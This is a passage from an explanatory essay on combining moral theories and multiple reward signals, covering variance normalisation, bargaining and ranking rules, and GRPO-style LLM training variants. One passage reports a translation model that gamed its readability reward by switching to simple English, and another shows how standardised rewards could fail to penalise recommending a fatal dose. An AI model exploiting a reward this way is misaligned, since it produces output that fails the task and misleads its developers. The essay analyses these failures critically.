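| Theory 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total with equal ranges | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Total with equal variances | 1.11 | 1.04 | 0 | 1.04 |
| Total with equal variances, without D | 1.02 | 1.10 | 0 | |

Both theories' scores already have a range of 1, so under equal ranges B and D, the options favoured by the more probable theory 2, tie for first. The standard deviations are 0.43 for theory 1 and 0.50 for theory 2. Equalising them makes a point on theory 1 worth 1.15 points on theory 2, which is enough to put A ahead. If we remove D, both standard deviations become 0.47 and B wins. Adding D therefore changes the winner from B to A, even though both theories rate D exactly as highly as B.

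### Equal say

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue for variance normalisation from a principle of equal say, which holds that theories with the same probability should have the same influence on decisions. They give two precise definitions of influence.

One argument for equalizing variances is geometric. A theory's scores for n options are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. A theory that scores every option equally has no influence, so we can measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest point with equal coordinates. This distance is the square root of the sum of (s(x) − m)² over all options x, where s(x) is the theory's score for x and m is its mean score. For a fixed number of options, the distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so theories with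 equal influence by this measure have equal variances.

The result depends on how we measure distance. If we use the largest difference on any single option, the same argument supports range normalisation. If we add up the absolute differences, it supports equalising the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find ordinary distance the most natural because it treats all directions alike, but they don't think this settles the matter.

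Their other argument adapts the idea of voting power. Suppose someone has no idea how their confidence will be divided among theories, and then becomes slightly more confident in one of them. If that theory puts a gap of g between two options, the chance that the extra confidence reverses the choice between them is proportional to g. A reversal is an improvement of g by the theory's own standard, so the expected improvement is proportional to g². The sum of g² over all pairs of options is a multiple of the variance. In the example, theory 1 puts a gap of 1 between three pairs and theory 2 between four, so their variances are in the ratio 3 to 4.

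If we count only the chance of changing the decision, each pair of options contributes the gap between them, g, instead of g², and we should equalise the average gap. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to count the size of the improvement as well. They measure that size in the rescaled units, though, so their argument shows that variance normalisation is fair by its own measure but can't show that a rescaled point matters equally on every theory.

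### Which options to count

In 2000, the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed equalising the theories' ranges within each decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call methods that rescale within each decision *narrow*, and show that every narrow method can produce cycles. With only two options, as in Takeshita and colleagues' pairs of actions, a narrow method amounts to a vote among the theories weighted by their probabilities. Majority votes over several pairs can form a cycle.

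Narrow methods also don't account for how much is at stake in each decision. A lie, for example, may matter far more on Kant's theory than on a utilitarian one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer *broad* methods, which calculate the range or variance over all the decisions a person might face, weighted by how likely each was before the person had any evidence.

Their main case against equal ranges concerns the broad version. Someone has 99% confidence in a utilitarian theory, whose best outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save this person's family of four. With equal ranges, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as falling from the best outcome to the worst is on the utilitarian one. If a happy life is worth one point and a life of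 agony minus one, saving the family gains 4 points out of a range of 20 billion. The person should then tell the truth unless absolutism has a probability below about one in five billion.

Equal variances give utilitarianism more weight here, because most options are far from its extremes, while the absolutist theory puts every option in one of two groups. How much this helps depends on the other options. Suppose the absolutist theory forbids half of them, so lying is two standard deviations worse than telling the truth. The expected loss from lying is then 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. Saving four lives outweighs this only if the standard deviation on the utilitarian theory is below about 200 lives. Under this method, a person who could have made many decisions affecting thousands of people should still tell the truth.

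Broad methods need a probability for every option a person might ever have faced, which nobody can supply. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this because they want a standard for correct decisions, not a practical procedure. Anyone who uses the rule in practice has to choose a smaller set of options, and this choice can determine the answer.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give an example in which a philanthropist receives four grant applications:

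| | All sentient creatures matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the philanthropist thinks the two theories are equally likely. Without the rat study, rescaling to equal variance favours eradicating the disease. Adding the study, which nobody would fund, raises the standard deviation on the first theory from 4 to 28. Rescaling then shrinks the gaps between the other applications on that theory, and the cash grant narrowly wins instead.

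Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest calculating the variance only over options that are not dominated, where an option is dominated if another is at least as good on every theory and better on one. This excludes the rat study and makes B win in the four-option example, with or without D. But an undominated option can have the same effect. If one theory rates an option slightly above all the others and another theory rates it as a catastrophe, including it shrinks the gaps between all the other options on the second theory.

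### Theories on which little is at stake

Another objection to equal say is that fairness applies to people. We can treat a person unfairly by ignoring their preferences, but it is hard to see how we could wrong a theory. If little is at stake according to a theory, our representation of the theory should reflect that.

Broad variance normalisation partly meets this objection, because a theory can still treat one decision as less important than another. But it can't represent a theory on which little is at stake in general. The amplified theories that MacAskill and colleagues described, which differ only in the absolute size of the gaps in value between options, become identical after rescaling. And if two versions of utilitarianism differ only in whether animals count, the gaps will usually be larger on the version that includes animals. Equalising the variances then makes a human life worth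 less on that version, although it seems obvious that human lives are equally valuable on both.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say reveals how they really compare. They recommend it more confidently for limiting the influence of fanatical theories and for choosing a scale when there is no fact about the right one. The objection is strongest when there is such a fact, so *Moral Uncertainty* recommends variance normalisation only for theories that can't be compared.

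### Nash bargaining

Another way to avoid choosing a common unit is to treat the theories as parties to a negotiation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply a standard solution from bargaining theory, named after the mathematician John Nash. If uᵢ(a) is option a's score on theory i and pᵢ is the theory's probability, we choose the option that maximises the product of the terms

(uᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^pᵢ.

Here dᵢ is the theory's score for the *disagreement point*, which in an ordinary negotiation is what happens if the parties don't reach a deal. The result doesn't depend on any theory's unit, as with the product rule that Hall and colleagues recommend for the power grid. It doesn't depend on any theory's zero either, because adding a constant to a theory's scores changes uᵢ(a) and dᵢ equally.

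The method allows lotteries between options. If the disagreement point in the four-option example is the worst score on each theory, which is 0, then a lottery that selects A with probability q and otherwise selects B or D has a product of q^0.48 × (1 − q)^0.52. This is highest when q is 0.48, so the chance of selecting an option that scores highest on a theory equals the probability that the theory is true. Removing D doesn't change the result.

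But theories don't actually negotiate, so someone has to choose the disagreement point. It could be the worst available score on each theory, the result of picking a theory at random and following it, or the outcome of doing nothing. In the grant example, using the worst available scores causes the same reversal as equalizing variances. Without the rat study, the disagreement point is (10, 0), and eradicating the disease has the highest product of gains. With the rat study, the point is (−50, 0), and the cash grant wins with 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for eradication. Ignoring dominated options prevents the reversal here too.

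The answer can also depend on whether we consider decisions together. In another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a woman must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She finds two theories equally plausible. They disagree about both decisions, and the decision that matters much more on one theory matters much less on the other. If she applies the Nash method to each decision separately, she tosses a coin for each, with an expected score of 0 on both theories. If she applies it to both decisions together, she follows each theory on the decision that matters more on that theory, which scores 9 on both.

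Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend a bargaining approach partly because it can justify dividing donations between causes in proportion to one's confidence in the theories behind them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt agree that many people are drawn to splitting their money this way, but point out that the Nash method ranks a weighted coin toss that sends all the money to one cause equally with the split. The coin toss would probably not satisfy the same people. In their 2019 draft, they tentatively favoured a version of expected choice-worthiness with equal variances. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they leave the question open.

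### Trolley problems for a learning agent

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, compared variance normalisation with a method they call Nash voting. Each theory has its own voter with a fixed budget of votes. At each step, the voters cast votes of any size for or against each action, and the action with the highest total, weighted by the theories' probabilities, wins. Each voter is trained to spend its budget in the way that produces the best outcomes according to its theory. Despite its name, Nash voting doesn't use the bargaining formula.

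The researchers tested both methods in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it onto a track where it will hit one. Under the utilitarian theory, doing nothing scores −X and diverting scores −1. Under the duty-based theory, only harm that the agent causes counts, so doing nothing scores 0 and diverting scores −1.

When each episode contained a single decision, Nash voting favored the more probable theory however many people were in danger, because both voters spent their whole budgets on that decision. When each episode contained two trolley problems, voters learned to save some votes in case the second decision mattered more, and the number of people in danger began to affect the outcome. Variance voting responded to that number even with a single decision. It divides a theory's scores by a standard deviation based on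 its average variance across all the situations the agent meets, so putting more people in danger in one situation still widens the gap between the scores of the options there.

Variance voting was also better at compromise. In another version, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley (−1 on the utilitarian theory and −4 on the duty-based one), divert it towards two people (−2 and −1) or do nothing (−X and 0). Nash voting almost always chose one theory's favourite option, either pushing the man or doing nothing. Variance voting diverted the trolley when the theories had similar probabilities.

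But variance voting failed when the researchers added a "doomsday" action, which scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the other theory. Neither theory recommends this action, yet its presence made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. We can see why by equalising variances in a single decision with five people in danger. Without the doomsday action, the agent diverts the trolley if utilitarianism has a probability above 50%. Adding the action raises the standard deviations to about 140 and 4.5, and the threshold to 89%. Averaging over many situations doesn't remove this effect if the action is available in all of them. Nash voting was not affected, but its training was often unstable.

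### Several rewards in one training run

Developers make a similar choice when they train a language model with several rewards. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates a group of responses to each prompt and scores them. The *advantage* of response j is

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R,

where R stands for the rewards in the group. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. This is narrow variance normalisation, with the group as the set of options. When there are only two responses, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, the division keeps only the information about which scored higher.

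When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up and then standardise the total. Dividing the total by one number doesn't change how much a point of one reward counts relative to a point of another. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that if the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the total's. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98 and the model learns almost entirely from the second reward.

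A reward with a small weight can also dominate. If every response in a group fails at the main task, a small bonus accounts for all the variation in reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation scales that variation up to the usual size. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found that varying the weight of such a bonus tenfold made no consistent difference to the size of the advantages, and that training collapsed at every setting.

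### Standardising each reward

MO-GRPO standardises each reward within the group and then adds the results. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 5, each reward then has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. Changing a reward's unit or zero point has no effect, so a developer who wants one reward to count for more has to apply the weight after standardising.

Ichihara and colleagues trained three small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, readability scores rose while accuracy fell below its starting level in all three. In one example, a model stopped writing Japanese altogether and produced simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's:

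| Model | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |

MO-GRPO clearly prevented the worst failures. The cause of the largest number in the table is less clear, because Qwen's accuracy and readability scores barely changed during MO-GRPO training.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also standardise each reward separately, then standardise the sum across the whole batch of prompts. Their main criticism of GRPO is that it loses distinctions between responses. Suppose there are two possible rewards and one of two responses earns neither. GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other response earns one reward or both. In GDPO, before the sum is standardised, the advantages are twice as large if it earns both.

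*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO gives the same advantage to any two responses with equal total rewards in otherwise identical groups, while standardising each reward separately generally doesn't. Giving them the same advantage is a fault only if the total was the wrong measure, because a developer who has chosen the weights carefully should want equal totals to count equally.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with GDPO to call software tools reached an average accuracy of 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.3%. When the researchers rewarded another small model for correct answers and for staying within a length limit, it scored 29.4% on a set of competition maths problems with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The model had scored 29.8% before training, so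 GDPO mainly avoided a loss of accuracy while making answers much shorter.

Changing the weights was not a reliable control under either method. Halving the weight of the length reward hardly changed how often a larger model exceeded the limit on these problems. Rewarding short answers only when they were correct worked better. This gives correctness priority over length, which equalising variances cannot do. With GDPO, the new reward raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

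*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original total and changes only the divisor. It replaces the standard deviation with the square root of the sum of the entries in the rewards' correlation matrix. For two rewards, the divisor is 1.41 if they are uncorrelated and 2 if they are perfectly correlated. Tripling a reward still triples its contribution to the total, so CorrGRPO doesn't equalise the rewards' influence on which responses the model learns to prefer. The new divisor changes how strongly the model learns from each prompt.

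Hu and colleagues tested the methods on programming, using seven rewards with weights from 0.05 for correct formatting to 0.60 for passing every test. The table gives the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks:

| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
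| 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

CorrGRPO did best at every size, and GDPO was clearly better than GRPO only at the largest. Hu and colleagues attribute CorrGRPO's results to how it responds to correlations. Another possible reason is that it doesn't stretch small differences between responses to match large ones.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also reports mixed results for GDPO. On science questions, GDPO's overall score was 3.5 points higher than GRPO's for one model, 0.1 points higher for another and 0.7 points lower for a third. The paper describes GDPO's standardisation as an implicit way of weighting rewards. This seems right, and it explains why GDPO helps most when the original units were arbitrary and one reward dominated the others.

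### When one reward is for safety

If one reward measures helpfulness and the other measures safety, giving them equal variance assumes that one standard deviation of safety is worth one standard deviation of helpfulness. GDPO and MO-GRPO calculate the standard deviations separately for each prompt, so the value of a point of safety changes from prompt to prompt.

Suppose a model writes four responses to a question about baking and four to a question about medication. In each group, the responses score 5, 5, 5 and 9 for helpfulness. The last baking response omits a minor warning, so the safety scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99. The last medical response recommends a fatal dose, so the safety scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Standardising turns both sets of safety scores into 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, and turns the helpfulness scores into the same numbers with the signs reversed. The two standardised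 scores add up to zero for every response, so training on these totals would not discourage the model from recommending the fatal dose.

Changing the weights on the rescaled scores doesn't help. If safety has more weight than helpfulness, the model learns to avoid both of the last responses, and if it has less, the model learns to prefer both. But if we add the original scores, multiplying safety by any number between 4 and 400 makes the model prefer the better baking answer and avoid the fatal dose. This requires safety scores that mean the same thing for different prompts, and someone willing to defend a multiplier in that range.

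The penalty for an unsafe response also depends on how common such responses are. If safety is scored 0 or 1 and one response out of 16 is unsafe, its standardised safety score is −3.9. If eight are unsafe, each gets −1, and if all 16 are unsafe, each gets 0. Calculating the standard deviation over many prompts would preserve the difference between a missing warning and a fatal dose. But the exchange rate between evaluators would still depend on how much the model's responses vary, so each unsafe response would count for more as they became rarer.

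In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026), the developer sets a limit on how often the model may violate a constraint, such as 1% of the time, instead of a fixed weight. The constraint's weight rises while violations exceed the limit and falls once they are below it. The method also standardises each component separately before adding them. If the components were added first, changing one constraint's weight would change the shared divisor and therefore the effect of all the others. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a similar method to train robots.

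A developer who sets a limit on violations no longer has to decide how much helpfulness a unit of safety is worth, but does have to decide how many violations are acceptable. Girgis and colleagues count each violation as 1, so a missing warning and a fatal dose would still count equally unless the developer set a separate limit for each.

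## Rules that use only rankings

Rescaling an evaluator's scores changes their unit but keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Someone who distrusts those gaps can keep only the order in which each evaluator ranks the options. The combined result then can't depend on the unit, zero point or spacing of anyone's scores. But by Arrow's theorem, any rule for combining the rankings must violate at least one of the theorem's five conditions.

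### Following the most probable theory

For moral theories, the simplest such rule is Gracely's advice to follow the most probable theory. Philosophers call this rule *My Favourite Theory*. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, argue that it gives consistent choices over time without comparing theories' units. It violates Arrow's non-dictatorship condition, because one theory determines every choice while it remains the most probable.

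MacAskill and colleagues use the case of Julia as an objection. Julia is a judge who is confident that a man accused of murder is innocent. A crowd outside the court will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. If she orders a retrial, another court will acquit him later, when a riot is much less likely.

| Theory | Probability | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 35% | Convict, retrial, acquit |
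| Common-sense morality | 34% | Retrial, acquit, convict |
| Duty-based theory | 31% | Acquit, retrial, convict |

Under My Favourite Theory, Julia should convict, although theories with a total probability of 65% rank conviction last. Every theory ranks a retrial first or second.

The rule's results also depend on how we count theories. Someone may be almost certain that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off, but unsure how much more. If each possible weighting counts as a separate theory, utilitarianism could be the most probable theory, and the rule would then follow it in every case. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, thinks a principle for telling theories apart can solve this problem, but he now rejects the rule for another reason.

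Suppose two theories are equally likely, and a new argument will soon raise the probability of one to 60%. A person will then choose between a bold option, which scores 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and a cautious option, which scores 4 on both. My Favourite Theory always selects the bold option. If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it, so the expected score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The expected score is the same if the second theory is true. Always choosing the cautious option scores 4 on both, so My Favourite Theory does worse by each theory's standard. This result doesn't depend on comparing one theory's points with the other's.

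Gustafsson argues that the problem extends to other rules that avoid such comparisons, including the Borda rule. In this example, with two theories and two options, Borda also selects the option that the more probable theory ranks higher. The argument assumes that the sizes of each theory's gaps between options are meaningful. It is therefore a strong reason to keep that information when a theory provides it, but it doesn't count against using ranks for a theory that provides only a ranking.

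### The Borda rule for moral theories

MacAskill proposed the Borda rule for theories that only rank options. Under each theory, an option gets one point for every option the theory ranks below it. We multiply these points by the theory's probability and add the results across theories. In Julia's case, a retrial gets 35 × 1 + 34 × 2 + 31 × 1 = 134 points, acquittal gets 96 and conviction gets 70.

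Majority voting also favours a retrial, which beats conviction by 65 to 35 and acquittal by 69 to 31. Many voting theorists prefer rules that always select such a Condorcet winner when there is one. MacAskill and colleagues reject these rules because they can respond perversely when a person becomes more confident in a theory. In their example, a military commander has four options and takes five theories seriously:

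| Ranking, best first | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5 | 5 |
| D, A, B, C | 3 | 3 |
| D, A, C, B | 3 | 3 |
| B, C, D, A | 4 | 4 |
| C, D, B, A | 1 | 5 |

One popular majority rule selects the option whose worst defeat is smallest. At first this is D, which loses to C by 10 to 6. The commander then hears a good argument for the fifth theory and raises its weight from 1 to 5. Now B has the smallest worst defeat (11 to 9), so the rule switches from D to B. But the fifth theory ranks D above B, so raising its weight made the choice worse by that theory's own standard. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every rule that always selects the Condorcet winner can fail in this way.

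Borda can't, because extra weight on a theory adds more points to the options it ranks higher. Here the winner changes from A, which the fifth theory ranks last, to D, which it ranks second.

Other rules that award points for each position pass the same test. Of these rules, only Borda satisfies cancellation, the condition that all options tie if the theories split evenly over every pair. Suppose one theory ranks three options ABC and an equally likely theory ranks them CBA. Cancellation requires a tie, but a cautious person might prefer B, which neither theory ranks last. MacAskill and colleagues reply that if we should be neutral about risk when we know the sizes of gains and losses, we should also be neutral when we know only ranks.

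I don't find this reply convincing. Being neutral about risk means weighing gains and losses by their probability, and a theory that only ranks options has no gains and losses to weigh. Borda supplies them by treating the step from first to second as equal to the step from second to third. When some theories have interval scales and others don't, MacAskill and colleagues also tentatively suggest rescaling the Borda scores to the same variance as the other theories' scores and adding them all together, though they deny that this turns a ranking into a real measure of choice-worthiness.

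### What counts as one option

A Borda score depends on how many options there are, and it isn't always clear how to count them. In another example from the book, Sophie faces a trolley problem with three options: doing nothing, flipping a switch to divert the train, or pushing a large man in front of it. She gives 40% probability to utilitarianism, which ranks flipping first, pushing second and doing nothing last. She splits the remaining 60% equally between two Kantian theories that rank doing nothing first. One ranks flipping above pushing, and the other ranks them equally.

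To allow for ties, we subtract the number of options ranked above each option from the number ranked below it. The table shows what happens if Sophie notices that she can flip the switch to the left or to the right:

| | Do nothing | Flip the switch | Push the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| One way to flip | 40 | 50 | −90 |
| Two ways to flip | 60 | 50 each | −160 |

The second way of flipping makes doing nothing the winner, although no theory has changed its view of anything.

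MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving each option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1. An option's score is then the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. If flipping has a size of ⅓, flipping left and flipping right might each have a size of ⅙. The scores then stay the same however finely we divide the option.

This solves the problem of duplicates but leaves the sizes unspecified. In Sophie's case, flipping the switch beats doing nothing only if pushing the man has a size above 2/7. If all three options have equal sizes, its size is ⅓, which is just enough, but if its size is ¼, Sophie should do nothing. It is hard to see what could make one of these sizes correct, or why they should determine whether she flips the switch.

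This sensitivity to other options violates Arrow's independence condition. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) argues that the condition is stricter than it needs to be. It prevents a minor candidate from splitting the vote, but it also prevents a rule from taking into account how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. Borda's rule responds to something like strength, since an option gains more over a rival when a voter ranks it five places higher than when a voter ranks it one place higher. Whether that gap measures strength depends on which options lie between the two.

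### Majority cycles and maximal lotteries

Preference training can use majorities differently, because a language model doesn't have to give the same response every time. Suppose 30% of people rank three responses ABC, 30% rank them BCA and 40% rank them CAB. A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30, so the majorities form a cycle.

Borda selects C, with 110 points against 100 for A and 90 for B. But B beats C if we remove A. Developers who replace each pair's labels with the majority's choice before fitting a reward get a different rule, which counts how many majority contests each response wins. Here each response wins one contest, so all three tie.

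A *maximal lottery* avoids breaking the cycle at an arbitrary point. It assigns probabilities to the responses so that no other choice of probabilities would beat it on average. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C, and let the margin of a contest be the winner's share minus the loser's, which is 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 for the three contests above. To avoid losing on average to a model that always gives the same response, the lottery must satisfy three conditions:

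- Against A, it gains 0.4 when it produces C and loses 0.4 when it produces B, so 0.4c − 0.4b must be at least 0.
- Against B, 0.4a − 0.2c must be at least 0.
- Against C, 0.2b − 0.4a must be at least 0.

Therefore c is at least b, b is at least 2a, and 2a is at least c. This means b, c and 2a must be equal, so the lottery produces A 20% of the time and B and C 40% of the time each. If the lottery doesn't lose to any single response, it also doesn't lose to any mixture of them.

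These probabilities don't measure popularity. B has the lowest Borda score but is as likely to be chosen as C. Suppose 5% of people change their ranking from BCA to ABC, moving A from last place to first. A now does better against both rivals, but its probability stays at 20% because it depends on the margin between B and C, which hasn't changed. C's probability rises to 50% and B's falls to 30%.

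A maximal lottery doesn't represent minorities in proportion to their numbers either. If one response beats every other by 51 to 49, it gets all the probability. Exact copies of a response split its probability without changing that of other responses, which is an advantage over Borda. But according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, adding a near-copy can change the lottery no matter how similar it is to the original. A majority vote between the two versions counts a slight preference as much as a strong one.

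Maximal lotteries give up one of Arrow's conditions, the requirement of an overall ranking. We can still compare any two lotteries by how people vote between the responses those lotteries produce, without considering other responses, but these comparisons can form cycles.

### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues applied the same idea to whole language models, calling it *Nash learning from human feedback*. In place of a reward model, developers train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. Because it doesn't have to give each response a score, it can represent cyclic preferences. The goal is a language model whose responses people prefer at least half the time over those of any other model. For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses and no KL penalty, the solution is the maximal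 lottery.

Training repeats four steps:

1. The language model and an opponent each write a response to the same prompt.
2. The preference model estimates the chance that people would prefer the language model's response, and this chance serves as the reward.
3. An algorithm adjusts the language model towards responses with higher rewards, subject to the usual KL penalty.
4. The developers replace the opponent with one based on the updated model.

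If the opponent π′ stayed fixed, the best policy would be

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(P(y ≻ π′)/λ) / Z(x),

where P(y ≻ π′) is the chance that people prefer y to a response from the opponent. This is the earlier formula for KL-penalised training with a win rate in place of the reward. The win rate is a Borda score in which the opponent's responses are the comparison set, so the difference from ordinary preference training lies in updating the opponent.

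In the example above, an opponent that produces A, B and C equally often gives them win rates of 50%, 47% and 53%, counting ties as half. Training therefore starts by favouring C. But B is the best reply to C, A is the best reply to B, and C is the best reply to A, so a model that switched fully to the best reply each time would cycle forever. Munos and colleagues reduce this problem by training against a mixture of the current model and the reference policy. When the KL penalty applies to both players, the game has exactly one equilibrium, which is the target of training.

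The method treats win rates as quantities, so a response that wins 90% of the time gets a larger reward than one that wins 60%. But everyone's vote counts equally in the win rate, however much they care.

It is unclear how much the ability to represent cycles helps in practice. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several methods, including Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which also trains a model against its own earlier versions. Their own method, GPRL, uses a preference model with three separate dimensions. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, preferred each model's answers to a fixed set of reference answers. The last column corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

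| Training method | Can represent cycles | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward | No | 40.5% | 41.9% |
| SPPO with a Bradley-Terry reward | No | 40.9% | 42.6% |
| SPPO with a general preference model | Yes | 41.6% | 39.5% |
| GPRL | Yes | 48.3% | 56.5% |

Within SPPO, switching to a model that can represent cycles barely changed the raw win rate and lowered the length-corrected one, because the answers became longer. GPRL did much better with the same preference model. But it also standardises each dimension separately, and when one starts to dominate, it reweights the dimensions and raises the KL penalty. These features seem a more likely explanation for its better results than the ability to represent cycles. GPRL isn't purely ordinal either, because it adds up the dimensions after rescaling them to equal variance.

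### Ranks within a group of responses

Developers can also discard magnitudes when they have only one reward model. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, argue that a reward model trained on comparisons is better at telling which response is better than by how much. They therefore change how GRPO turns rewards into advantages. GRPO standardises the rewards within each group of responses to a prompt. GOPO (Group Ordinal Policy Optimization) ranks them and gives the response in place k out of G an advantage of

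2 − 4(k − 1)/(G − 1).

The best response always gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. GRPO already ignores how widely a group's rewards spread, so what GOPO removes is the relative size of the gaps:

| Rewards | GRPO advantages | GOPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.90, 0, −0.32, −0.63, −0.95 | 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 |
| 9, 8, 7, 6, 0 | 0.95, 0.63, 0.32, 0, −1.90 | 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 |

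If the 9 in the first row is a fluke of the reward model, GOPO limits the damage. If it marks the only correct answer, GOPO encourages the second response, which is wrong, half as strongly as the correct one.

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts and to chat, with eight responses per prompt. GPT-5 compared the two methods' answers on five criteria, such as correctness and verbosity, and the answer that won on most criteria won the comparison. These are GOPO's win rates against GRPO after equal numbers of training steps, averaged over three settings for how randomly the models chose their words:

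| Model size (parameters) | Summaries, all checkpoints | Summaries, end of training | Chat, all checkpoints | Chat, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 55% | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| 4 billion | 53% | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| 8 billion | 57% | 56% | 53% | 57% |

GOPO was usually ahead, but rarely by much. Its larger benefit was speed. It matched GRPO's best reward on new prompts in about half as many steps. At that point, GPT-5 preferred its answers to the fully trained GRPO model's 50–53% of the time.

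Part of this speed may come from GOPO's larger advantages rather than from its use of ranks. With eight responses, GOPO's advantages have a standard deviation of 1.31, compared with 1 for GRPO. Multiplying every advantage by 1.31 has much the same effect as cutting the weight of the KL penalty by about a quarter. Choi and colleagues note that GOPO moves away from the reference policy faster. A comparison at equal KL divergence, or with GRPO's advantages scaled up to match, would show the effect of discarding reward magnitudes more clearly.

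GOPO still makes two assumptions about the size of differences. It spaces ranks evenly, which treats the gap between first and second place as equal to the gap between seventh and eighth. It also gives every group the same range, from 2 to −2, which makes every prompt count equally. Like GRPO, it can therefore penalise a missing warning as heavily as a fatal dose.

Arrow's theorem doesn't limit GOPO, because there is only one evaluator, the reward model, and so no disagreement to resolve. If a developer added up the ranks from several reward models, the result would be a Borda score within each group. This score would violate Arrow's independence condition, since one response's lead over another would depend on which other responses were in the group.

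### Ranking policies by volume

When several people have different reward functions for one agent, such as a household robot, the options are the agent's possible policies. There are infinitely many of these, so nobody can count how many a given policy beats. In 2024, Parand Alamdari, Soroush Ebadian and Ariel Procaccia proposed a solution they call *policy aggregation*.

We can describe a policy by how often it leads the agent to take each action in each situation. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid shape. A person's average reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so each level of reward corresponds to a flat slice through the shape. The share of the shape's volume on the lower side of the slice is the share of policies that are worse for that person. Changing the unit or zero of the person's rewards doesn't affect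 this share, so we can use it as a rank. We can then apply voting rules much as usual. Borda chooses the policy with the highest total share across people, and approval voting can treat each person as approving a fixed top share of policies.

Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses among three actions. The first person gets a reward of 1 from action A and nothing from the others, and the second gets 100 from action B and nothing from the others. If the robot maximized the sum of the rewards, it would always choose B. A policy that chooses A a fraction t of the time is better for the first person than a share 1 − (1 − t)² of all policies, measured by volume, and the same formula holds for the second person with B. The Borda total, which adds the two people's shares, is highest when the robot divides its time equally between A and B. That policy is better for each person than 75% of policies.

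Working with volumes also means that a theorem in geometry applies. It guarantees that, for every person, the policy at the shape's centre of mass is at least as good as 1/e (about 37%) of all policies, regardless of the number of people or their rewards.

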